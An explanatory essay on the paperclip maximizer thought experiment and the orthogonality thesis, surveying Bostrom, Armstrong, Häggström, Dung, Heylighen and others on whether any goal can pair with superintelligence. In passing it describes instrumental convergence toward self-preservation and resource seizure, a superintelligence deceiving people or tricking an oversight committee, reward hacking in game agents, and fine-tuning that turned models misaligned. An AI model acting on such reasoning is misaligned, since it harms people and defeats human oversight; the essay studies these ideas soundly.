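# The Paperclip Maximizer and the Orthogonality Thesis: The Argument and Its Objections

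## What the paperclip maximizer is meant to show

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use this thought experiment to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent it is. If the thesis is true, a machine could surpass humanity at science, strategy and engineering and still have no final goal except making paperclips. Critics reply that such a capable mind would recognize that paperclips are worthless, or would reconsider its goal and drop it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which version of the thesis is meant, because people have used the name for several different claims.

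### Origin of the example

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the example into the academic literature in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He was warning against assuming that a superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field, would have human motives. Such a machine might serve humanity with no wish to free itself, or its only goal might be "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", in which case it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the essay, Bostrom uses the same example to illustrate an accident in which well-meaning programmers make a serious mistake in the goal system, and the machine converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

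It is uncertain who first thought of the paperclip example. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) credits Bostrom's essay in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. A wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips there in March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented the essay at a conference, but Bostrom may already have written it by March.

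Bostrom and Yudkowsky also explain the machine's origin differently. In Bostrom's version, the programmers accidentally get the goal wrong. According to the LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky imagined that the designers give the machine some other goal, and its internal processes then settle on one that looks arbitrary to a human observer. The difference matters for engineers but much less for the orthogonality thesis, because both stories are possible only if a superintelligence can have such a goal.

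Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), nine years after the essay. The paper discusses the paperclip maximizer alongside an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that wants only to calculate digits of pi forever. Before giving these examples, it describes a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. The political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but they are close neighbours in that space. Even an alien would probably have evolved, and so might care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

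Paperclips suit this purpose because they are dull. As the LessWrong entry explains, nobody is likely to build such a machine, and the goal stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. A reader who imagines a machine devoted to curing cancer may assume, without noticing, that it is compassionate, but few readers will make that mistake about a machine devoted to making paperclips.

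### Goals, utility and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only as a means. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article by Yudkowsky and other editors, describes aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that humans make. People would make enormous numbers of paperclips, but only as an instrumental goal, and they would stop when the payments stopped. For a paperclip maximizer, paperclips are the final goal. Steel, factories and money are instrumental goals, and it would give up any of them for a better way to get paperclips.

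A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an agent can rank its plans. To score a plan, the agent multiplies the number for each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome under the plan, and adds up the results:

expected utility of a plan = Σ (probability of outcome, given the plan) × (utility of outcome)

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the machine by a utility function that is linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds that each one lasts. If all paperclips last equally long, the billionth adds as much as the first. A plan with an even chance of producing a million paperclips or none then scores 500,000, while a plan certain to produce 400,000 scores 400,000, so the machine takes the risk. If the safe plan would also save a city, its score would not change unless the city went on to make paperclips. The machine can calculate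 imperfectly and still behave this way, as long as it prefers, of two actions whose consequences it has assessed, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

In the thesis, "intelligence" has a deliberately narrow sense. Bostrom means something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, whatever the ends are. This skill is called instrumental intelligence here. An agent shows it by working out where the richest ore lies, which alloy bends without snapping, and how to win over the mine's owners. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the thesis from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, Stuart Armstrong remarks that "efficiency" would be a better word, since all that matters is whether the agent can achieve its goals across varied situations.

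Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to distinguish this narrow sense of intelligence from a richer notion of rationality. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still plan flawlessly, and planning well is all Bostrom means by intelligence. Much of the later dispute depends on this definition. A critic may argue that an intelligent being must have sensible goals, and so refuse to call the paperclip maximizer intelligent, but the machine would still have the same abilities.

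### The thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". This can be pictured as a graph with intelligence on the horizontal axis and final goals on the vertical axis, where each point is a logically possible agent. A crude wire-bending robot with a little planning ability and a superintelligence can both be in the row for paperclips, with the robot near the left edge and the superintelligence far to the right, because agents with the same final goal can differ in intelligence.

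The graph shows only which agents are possible. Even if an agent could exist at every point, almost all the machines people ever build might fall in one small region. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or a goal that respects human beings, even for designers who know how to build one.

The hedge "more or less" allows for some exceptions. Bostrom concedes that a very simple mind cannot hold a very complex goal, because the goal takes up memory and the agent must also connect it to its decision-making. Some other combinations are possible but unstable. For example, an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might not stay intelligent for long.

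Armstrong goes further and writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes two kinds of goal. The first is too complex to use, such as a goal whose description would fill five planets, or one that takes the agent twenty years to consult each time. The second refers to the agent's own intelligence, either directly, as in wanting to be much less efficient, or indirectly, as in wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. Armstrong defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He does not argue the case for unintelligent agents, since it is always possible to make an agent stupider.

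The Arbital article adds that an agent can achieve a goal only as far as the goal allows. For example, nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The article also excludes goals that specify how the agent must think as well as what it must bring about, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

None of these exceptions applies to the paperclip maximizer. Its goal can be described briefly and checked easily, does not mention the agent's intelligence, and sets a task that human factories already perform. A critic who points out that the thesis has exceptions therefore still has to explain why making paperclips, or a similar goal, should be one of them.

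### What the example does not claim

The orthogonality thesis does not predict that anyone will want to build a paperclip maximizer. It applies equally to benevolent machines. According to the Arbital article, the possible designs include nice AIs as well as AIs that make paperclips. Both the hope of building a safe superintelligence and the fear of a dangerous one depend on this range of possible designs.

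The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, so it does not imply that all goals are equally good or that morality is relative. A person can hold that a universe of paperclips would be an objective catastrophe for everyone and still think that a machine could pursue it. Bostrom allows that there may be objective moral facts. In his 2003 essay, he suggests that a superintelligence could surpass humans at moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, but he leaves it to the designers to specify the machine's original goals.

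The danger in the story comes from a further idea called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and removing threats. Even a harmless-sounding goal could therefore endanger people, because they might interfere with paperclip production and their bodies contain usable atoms. Orthogonality concerns which final goals an intelligent agent can have, while instrumental convergence concerns what the agent will do once it has one. Either could be true without the other. If every superintelligence had to be kind, it might still gather resources to help others, and if convergence failed, a paperclip maximizer could exist but keep its production small. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes a list of Yudkowsky's in which the two ideas are separate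 items, and Tarsney treats them as separate premises in the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

### Four versions of the thesis

The possibility claim, the most modest version, is that some possible highly intelligent agent has the goal in question. For paperclips, this means that at least one possible superintelligence pursues them for their own sake. Its design could be rare, clumsy and far beyond human engineering. The claim also does not require every design to accommodate every goal. The Arbital article gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose formula lets it care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so a goal about objects in the outside world would not fit it easily. One working example would establish the claim, so to refute it a critic has to show that no such agent could exist.

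The no-extra-difficulty claim, which the Arbital article calls the strong form, adds that an agent that wants paperclips need be no more complicated or defective than the task of making them requires. If the claim is right, a superintelligence that simply wants paperclips can be at least as good at making them as one that makes them because the aliens pay it. The claim would be false if the paperclip maximizer needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless its goal is, and if that blind spot also made it a worse thinker. The possibility claim could still be true in that case, since it doesn't require the paperclip maximizer's thinking to be unimpaired.

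Some people who take the risks of AI seriously doubt this strong form. In comments on the Arbital article, Yudkowsky proposed that a paperclip maximizer should be able to reach about 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with the same resources, and practically all of its technological sophistication. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that 99% confidence in the claim was far too high even if the standard were lowered to 50% efficiency, although he would then call it very likely. He suggested that a large mind might have to spend constant effort to keep its internal processes working for its official goal and not for their own spread. Agents that only wanted to expand their influence would not need to make that effort. But Christiano thought such a failure was much more likely to displace human values than the goal of making paperclips, so his doubt doesn't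 support the hope that intelligence brings good goals with it.

The buildability claim is about what human designers could make, since a design may exist in the abstract and still be beyond any method people could use. Armstrong therefore argues that if we can build such intelligent systems at all, their intelligence puts very little constraint on their final goals. Suppose a team that is able to build a superintelligence tries to make one that wants paperclips. On Armstrong's view, if the team failed, the machine's intelligence would not be the reason. The claim would be false if every method available to human builders produced a machine with some other goal, whatever the builders intended. Armstrong says only that his arguments make the claim more likely, not that they prove it.

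The likelihood claim is about which goals AI development will tend to produce, and the orthogonality thesis alone does not settle it. Armstrong points out that real systems will be built by particular teams using particular methods, probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. For those teams, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence will not give a system good goals if they fail to. Bostrom moves towards a likelihood claim when he writes that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. That is a judgement about engineering and needs separate evidence.

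It is easy to slip from one version of the thesis to another. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advocates defend a claim about what is theoretically possible, then draw conclusions from the much stronger claim that we should expect almost no relation between intelligence and motivation. This criticism applies to anyone who infers that the machines we build will probably resemble a paperclip maximizer just because one could exist, but not to Bostrom's definition, which covers only what is possible in principle.

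Each objection also needs to be matched to the claim it targets. A critic who holds that every superintelligence would recognise paperclips as worthless and therefore stop making them is attacking the possibility claim, and a single exception would refute the objection. A more cautious critic may say that a machine could go on wanting paperclips only by failing to understand something important. This objection targets the no-extra-difficulty claim, and it succeeds only if the failure also makes the machine worse at prediction and planning. The objection that a paperclip maximizer would reflect on its goal and revise it can target different claims, depending on how strong it is. It counts against the possibility claim if reflection must change the goal in every possible agent, and against the buildability claim if reflection would change it in every agent that humans could make. If reflection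 would merely tend to change the goal, the objection bears only on the likelihood claim.

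## Why any goal is thought to fit any level of intelligence

### Prediction and choice

The simplest argument for the orthogonality thesis starts from the factual question of how many paperclips there would be if someone followed a certain plan. The answer depends on ore deposits, machine tools and labour, and working it out doesn't require liking paperclips. The Arbital article adds a second factual question, how to find a plan that would produce a lot of paperclips. A machine that can answer both questions and then carries out the plan it finds is a paperclip maximizer. If a superintelligence could answer these questions better than we can, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer seems possible too.

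The machine's decision rule is short. If U is its utility function, the rule is:

choose the plan with the highest expected U

Suppose a machine controls a region's land, steel and labour, and has predicted the results of three plans.

| Plan | Predicted paperclips | Predicted people fed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Build factories on all the farmland | 900 million | 0 |
| Divide the land between factories and farms | 600 million | 50,000 |
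| Farm nearly all the land | 10 million | 100,000 |

If U counts paperclips, the machine builds factories on all the farmland, and if U counts people fed, it farms nearly all the land. If U gives one point for each paperclip and 10,000 for each person fed, the machine divides the land, because that plan scores 1.1 billion and the other two score 900 million and 1.01 billion. Changing U changes the machine's choice but not the predictions in the table, which come from knowledge of soil, steel and people. Better knowledge would help the machine whichever U it had.

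According to the Arbital article, a paperclip maximizer would study electromagnetism because doing so would lead to more paperclips later, even though it has no interest in the subject for its own sake. It therefore wouldn't fall behind a more curious rival for lack of interest. A critic who expects it to fall behind has noticed that studying physics would lead to more paperclips, and a machine that predicts at least as well as the critic would notice this too.

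The article also argues more generally that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, and the claim that no mind wants paperclips has to be true of every one. This is a reason to be wary of claims about all possible minds, but it applies equally to any other property a mind might have. The argument from factual questions is more informative because it shows how the agent would work.

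The example of aliens who pay a million dollars for each paperclip supports the no-extra-difficulty claim. Humans who accepted the offer would have no special trouble working out how to make paperclips. They would look for ore, design better machines, and keep harvesting food, because starving workers can't make paperclips. An agent that does the same thinking but wants the paperclips themselves would need the same knowledge of how to make them, and it wouldn't have to think about payment. It should therefore be able to do the job at least as well, without being more complicated or having a blind spot.

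The example shows that a mind with human values can plan for paperclips, but not that a mind without such values could plan equally well, or could have become intelligent in the first place. The paid humans have curiosity, loyalty and fear as well as intelligence, and their intelligence developed alongside those feelings. The article accepts that the thesis would also be in doubt if an agent had special difficulty keeping its goal or building successors that shared it.

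### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong begins with agents that could exist only in theory and works towards ones that people might build. His first example is AIXI, a mathematical formula for an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, favours the simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It accepts any reward signal, so it will pursue any goal that someone can measure and reward. No computer could run AIXI, but some computable approximations, such as AIXI-tl, are equally flexible. Armstrong sets aside the problem of measuring a goal, and both AIXI and AIXI-tl pursue only the reward signal.

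Armstrong extends the argument from theory to the physical world by imagining that an agent like AIXI, which would need impossible resources, has to design a physically possible machine to pursue its goal. One weakness is that the best possible machine for some goal might still not be very good. But Armstrong points out that if no efficient machine could pursue a particular goal, a human society could not build one even with a million years, huge resources and every reason to try. A society that pursued the goal directly would also have to fail, since Armstrong treats a society as a kind of algorithm. Both failures are very hard to believe when the goal is making paperclips.

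In the second step, Armstrong considers AIs about as capable as a person. If a design has an explicit utility function, its builders can write in any function they like. Many systems, including neural networks, have no such separate part, so he suggests other methods. One is to copy a human brain digitally, which should in principle let builders give an AI any goal that some human has had. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and builders could go further by altering a mind. For example, they could take a mind like that of a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and redirect the obsession to paperclips. Armstrong admits that this kind of change is speculative.

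Armstrong also suggests using threats. Many people with a gun to their head would work hard at almost any task, and the gun would not make them less intelligent. A designer could build the threat into the machine itself. One component would be a human-level planner that wants above all to survive, and another would count paperclips and punish or erase the planner if there were too few. The planner would still make paperclips only as a means to survive, so it is debatable whether the machine as a whole has paperclips as a final goal. It does by Armstrong's informal definition, which counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points.

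Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable at the third step, superintelligence, because people could reach it only through some process, such as self-improvement or design by other AIs, and that process might be unable to produce some goals. He distinguishes two claims an opponent could make. Convergence is the claim that every human-designed superintelligence would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the present range of human goals. Incompleteness is the weaker claim that no human-designed superintelligence could have goals of certain large categories. Incompleteness would refute the buildability claim, though it might not rule out the goal of making paperclips. People who expect every superintelligence to become moral are usually assuming convergence.

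If superintelligences converge on the same few goals, they must do so even when their designers try to prevent it. Suppose a team wants to build a paperclip maximizer and has heard that all superintelligences become moral. It will design the machine to be indifferent to morality and do everything it can to keep the goal from changing. If convergence is true, these precautions will fail, as will those of nearly every other team with an unusual goal. An AI with the goal of making paperclips will also fail to keep that goal as it tries to make itself more intelligent. Armstrong also asks why these failures should all lead to the same few goals, when accidents and faulty designs might be expected to produce more variety. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

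Another of Armstrong's arguments depends on separating prediction from choice. An Oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what a decision would lead to. If builders connected one to a human-level AI that wanted paperclips, the AI could ask how many paperclips each plan would yield and carry out the best one. In the example of the three plans, the Oracle would fill in the table and the AI would choose a row. Together they would form a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who denies this has to say that nobody could build such an Oracle, even though every superintelligence must make similar predictions for its own purposes.

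An opponent might accept that conclusion. Perhaps the only way to build a superintelligent predictor is to build an agent with goals of its own, which could refuse to answer or mislead the AI that asks the questions. Armstrong concedes a similar weakness in another of his proposals, in which a committee of human-level AIs checks a superintelligence and keeps it working towards their goal. The proposal fails if the superintelligence is far enough ahead to trick any such committee.

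### From possible to likely

Critics complain that Armstrong argues mainly against convergence, which is a stronger claim than is needed to contradict the thesis. He acknowledges that incompleteness would be enough, and that his argument about determined designers works less well against it. A more serious problem is that intelligence and goals could be closely related even if no goal were impossible. Suppose that 99 out of 100 superintelligences were kind, because nearly all developers wanted kind machines, and the other one made paperclips. Convergence would be false, and incompleteness might be too. But if we knew only that a machine was superintelligent, we would still have good reason to expect it to be kind.

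Armstrong's arguments support only the claim that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. His phrase "extremely little constraint" could also mean that almost any combination is as likely as any other, which his arguments don't show. The word "orthogonal" is ambiguous in a similar way. In geometry it means "at right angles", but people also use it to mean "uncorrelated", and a reader with that sense in mind will think the thesis says we can't infer anything about an agent's goals from its intelligence.

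### Do intelligence and values develop together?

The three-plan example is also unrealistic, because a real agent has far more plans to choose from. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, notes that a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10^88 different ways. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and life is much less restricted than chess. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore almost everything and concentrate on what is relevant. The difficulty of doing this is known as the frame problem. Heylighen argues that living things manage it through their values. Fear and taste, for example, direct an animal's attention to dangers and food, so it does not have to consider every possibility. He thinks an agent with one goal and a neutral picture of the world would be overwhelmed.

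Heylighen argues that language models avoid the frame problem because they have learned from human writing which continuations of a text are plausible, and that they have picked up human values in the process. A model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production might suggest new materials and machines, he argues, but it would never suggest making paperclips out of people. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

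In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) describes a conversation that fits this account. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave moral reasons.

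Because of the frame problem, no agent can follow the decision rule by checking every possible plan. It needs a way to pick out what is relevant, but that does not have to be moral. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s with no aim except winning, and they examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Heylighen objects that such shortcuts tend to depend on the particular problem, so a general agent would need something richer. Even so, that agent could learn to notice whatever matters for making paperclips, such as ore, energy and people who might interfere. Heylighen defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, so a tendency to focus on these things would count as a value. His argument gives a reason to think that intelligence needs some values, but not that those values must be humane.

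Training on human writing does not rule out monstrous answers either. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write flawed code, and the models then also produced text declaring themselves to be Nazis. The website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes this as slightly good news in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, because it suggests that good behaviours might occur together too. The result supports Heylighen's view that models learn values along with other things, but it also shows that further training can change those values for the worse. His argument is therefore best read as a claim about what is likely for models trained on human writing.

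*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) raises an objection based on computing power. In the three-plan example, one part of the machine predicts, another compares the plans, and U can be replaced without changing either. Many trained systems aren't divided this way. They learn directly which actions earn reward, because planning afresh at each step takes too much computing power. They may also learn only the facts that matter for their task, so they may do badly if someone gives them a different goal.

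This is a good reason to doubt that people will be able to swap the goals of a finished AI. It doesn't undermine the possibility claim, which doesn't require a single agent that can take any goal. An agent designed only to make paperclips might even need fewer resources than a general one, because it could ignore everything irrelevant to paperclips. The essay leaves open how many more resources a general agent needs at high levels of ability. If it needs far more, specialised systems may be much more common than general ones, and a paperclip maximizer may be too narrow to threaten anyone.

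Competition may also put some goals at a disadvantage. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals naturally lead to greater intelligence and more options have a Darwinian advantage. In the long run, this would favour agents that value intelligence itself, rather than morality or paperclips. But a paperclip maximizer can also seek intelligence as a means of making paperclips, so the advantage might be small. The argument is about which agents would survive, so it bears on the likelihood claim.

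### Evidence from trained systems

The philosopher Leonard Dung writes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a successful objection would have to show that an agent must have particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He thinks current AI research gives some reason to believe the opposite. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes to earn more. The trainers choose the reward function, the rule that decides what earns reward. Dung argues that training can make a system excellent at satisfying more or less any such rule. Even a large, sophisticated model can learn to pursue something as trivial as the score in a video game. If the reward function determines the system's goal, the goal and the skill can vary independently.

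Designers' mistakes in setting rewards illustrate his point. Some game-playing systems have found ways to score without playing the game as intended, for example by moving in circles forever. They became very good at earning the reward they were given, but that skill did not lead them to do what the designers wanted.

Dung admits that this argument has limits. A system may fail to learn if rewards are too rare. More importantly, nobody knows whether many different reward functions could produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems, as a superintelligence could. Rewarding a system only for paperclips might never teach it physics or negotiation. The argument also may not extend to other kinds of training, where it is harder to say what a system's final goal would be.

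Language models combine both kinds of training. They first learn to predict text, and companies then refine them with reinforcement learning. Another way to build a paperclip maximizer, then, might be to let a model learn general abilities from human writing and then reward it for making paperclips. The human values it had picked up may or may not survive, but the experiment with flawed code suggests that later training can change them a good deal.

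It is also doubtful that the reward function determines the goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied situations. The example weakens Dung's assumption that trainers choose a system's goal when they choose its reward, but it does not suggest that systems naturally arrive at moral goals. It fits Armstrong's suggestion that failed attempts to give an AI one goal might produce many others.

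One experimenter has presented results from language models as a direct challenge to the orthogonality thesis. *evidence of value convergence without rlhf*, a post on LessWrong, describes a test of base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained on human feedback. The models were given a fictional scenario about making a sentient alien species work without pay, and they advised against it in 41 of 50 trials (82%). The experimenter had earlier run 20 trials on each of several models trained to follow instructions, telling them to reason from first principles. *preliminary evidence for value convergence in ai models* calls the evidence from that earlier test "currently inconclusive".

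Base models were trained on much human writing that condemns slavery, so their answers do not show that intelligence alone leads to ethical conclusions. A better test would compare more and less capable models trained on the same text. A model can also give ethical advice about a story without having an ethical final goal. The answers are weak evidence for a likelihood claim about models trained on human writing, and do not count against the possibility claim.

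## Would a superintelligence see that paperclips are worthless?

Some critics expect good goals to come from intelligence itself, whatever text a machine has learned from. They think a superintelligence would discover that paperclips are worthless and stop making them. The argument needs four premises:

1. There are objective moral truths, and they rule out turning the world into paperclips.
2. A superintelligence would come to know these truths.
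3. Knowing a moral truth motivates any agent to act on it.
4. In a superintelligence, that motivation would outweigh every other goal.

It follows that no superintelligence would go on turning the world into paperclips. If the premises hold for every possible mind, the possibility claim is false. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) sets out a weaker version that allows exceptions. On this version, more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral ones, so they are less likely to have goals that morality forbids.

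### The case for the objection

The best reason to accept the second premise is that intelligence is general. A machine able to take over the world would have to master physics, strategy and human psychology, and it would be strange if its reasoning failed only in ethics. It would also work out truths that no instrument can detect, such as that there is no largest prime number, so a moral realist may ask why moral truths should be beyond it. Humans offer a precedent. Natural selection shaped our brains for survival and reproduction, yet people have used them to criticise their own instincts and extend their concern to strangers and animals.

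This line of thought also weakens the simplest argument for the paperclip maximizer. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) finds the orthogonality thesis plausible at first glance because we seem able to imagine an exceptionally skilled machine with that goal. But we can also imagine a brilliant scientist who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which he thinks is a hoax. We don't conclude from this that a superintelligence might reject evolution, because we would expect it to look at the evidence and change its mind. If it is also a fact that paperclips are worthless, being able to imagine a clever machine that misses this fact proves very little.

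The comparison is effective against anyone who relies on imagination alone. It is less effective against the argument that a machine could predict how many paperclips each plan would produce and choose the plan that produces the most. A machine that rejected evolution would make some bad predictions, for example about how bacteria in its cooling water would respond to a poison. It is much harder to name a prediction that a machine would get wrong because it was indifferent to morality.

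The Arbital article considers a similar challenge: whether the arguments for orthogonality would also show that a superintelligence could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. It concedes that the argument from the huge number of possible minds might seem to support both conclusions equally. But a machine that can't add will make mistakes in practical tasks, such as ordering steel, while a machine whose goal is paperclips can do science as well as one whose goal is happy people.

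### Are there moral truths, and would a machine find them?

The first premise proves little without the others, as the mathematician Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He answers two philosophers who think a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and drop bad ones. Häggström takes their example of a superintelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. If it worked out that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, it could accept either statement as fact and still care only about Go.

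Häggström therefore adds two conditions to moral realism. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn the true morality, and any such agent that learns it must act on it. He calls the combined view the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true, but admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his defence of the paperclip maximizer. He had argued, in part, that a machine which gave up paperclips for something worthier could never have had paperclips as its final goal. This assumes the point in dispute, that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of that kind, and Häggström concedes that his reasoning is slightly circular.

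Philosophers disagree about most of these claims. *Philosophers on Philosophy* describes a large online survey of philosophers that Bourget and Chalmers ran in October and November 2020. Dung reports that among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. On motivation, 41.18% of metaethicists favoured internalism and 44.80% favoured externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and have no motivation to do it. Among all 1,429 people who answered the motivation question, internalism led by 41.01% to 39.33%, according to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*.

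The objection needs both realism and internalism, and these figures do not show how many metaethicists hold both. If the same people answered both questions, the share could be from about 7% to 41%. It would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated, but lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists. Many internalists also hold a weaker form of the view than the objection requires. Each premise therefore has respectable support, but probably only a minority of specialists accept both.

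*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) takes a realist position and argues that humans should stop trying to control advanced AI by force and offer it a kind of social contract. Sekatskaya compares moral truths to mathematical ones. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove the same theorem correctly will all reach the same result. If moral truths are real in that way, Sekatskaya argues, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will come to share values. This is not certain, because we still don't know what the moral truths are or how anyone discovers them.

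That uncertainty matters for the second premise. Moral philosophers have no agreed method of proof like the one mathematicians use. Careful reasoning can remove contradictions from a set of moral beliefs, but two very different sets may both be consistent. A thinker's conclusions may then depend on what it started with, and a mind that started with no concern for anyone might reason faultlessly without ever finding the moral truth. A moral realist can accept all this, because the existence of moral truths does not guarantee that every intelligent mind will find them.

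Greater intelligence might even lead away from morality. *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* points out that education encourages people to question their goals and assumptions. If nothing is really worth pursuing, and this becomes more obvious as intelligence increases, a superintelligence would find no moral reason to give up paperclips.

### Can a belief motivate by itself?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Likewise, believing that it is wrong to kill people for paperclips would not stop a machine that had no desire to avoid doing wrong. If Hume was right, the third premise is false. He wrote that a person could prefer the end of the whole world to a scratched finger without going against reason. The Arbital article makes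 the equivalent claim about AI, that an agent with this preference could still understand the world accurately and plan well.

Many philosophers disagree with Hume. *Moral Motivation*, a post based on a chapter of the book *Ethical Intuitionism*, argues that reason sometimes produces moral judgements that motivate people independently of their desires. For example, someone who dreads visiting a sick relative may go simply because they think they should. A follower of Hume will answer that this person already had a general desire to do the right thing. It is hard to settle this by watching what people do, because both explanations predict the visit.

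Bostrom does not want the orthogonality thesis to depend on this dispute, so he suggests three ways it could be true even if Hume was wrong. One is that an agent may have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, which would make the fourth premise false. *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* doubts this is possible, because a moral belief is supposed to give a decisive reason to act, and so ought to motivate very strongly. But people often fail to act on reasons they consider decisive. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* gives the example of someone who believes they should take a friend to the airport, feels some motivation to do it, and still lies to get out of it. Even philosophers who think moral judgements always motivate allow that self-interest can win. A machine's desire for paperclips could be far stronger than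 that person's desire to avoid the trip.

Alternatively, high intelligence may not bring the kind of belief that motivates by itself. The post replies that skill at planning must surely include the ability to form accurate beliefs. That is true of beliefs that affect the plan, and a paperclip maximizer would have to know a lot about human ethics to predict what people would do and perhaps to deceive them. But it could know that people condemn murder, and how they would respond to a murder, without judging that murder is wrong.

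Bostrom also suggests that a superintelligence could be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. He adds that this would be so if someone could build the system to pursue any given final goal. According to the post, this merely restates the orthogonality thesis, which is a fair criticism of Bostrom's wording. AIXI, the ideal agent in Armstrong's argument, makes the idea more concrete. It chooses actions only by their expected reward, so a moral conviction could change its choice only by changing its prediction of reward.

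*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph of goals and intelligence. That would follow if they motivated every agent that could plan well, but Bostrom's three suggestions each describe a way a capable planner might escape their influence.

### Irrational or unintelligent?

Parfit imagines a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and who therefore chooses a more painful operation because it falls on a Tuesday. The man makes no factual mistake. He knows that the operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that the days of the week are only a human convention. If he is irrational, as Parfit thinks, the fault lies in what he cares about and not in his ability to predict or plan.

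Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. Comprehending them might require some faculty that an agent could lack while still being superb at planning. Such an agent would not be fully rational, but it would be intelligent in the instrumental sense that the thesis uses.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* calls this "a dubious definitional game". It suggests that Parfit's example persuades us because someone very good at planning could not remain indifferent to his future Tuesdays. This point has some merit, because the man does care about his pain once Tuesday arrives, so his plans keep defeating what he will later want. But the paperclip maximizer has no such conflict, since its goal is the same every day. A critic would need to find some other way its goal interferes with its planning.

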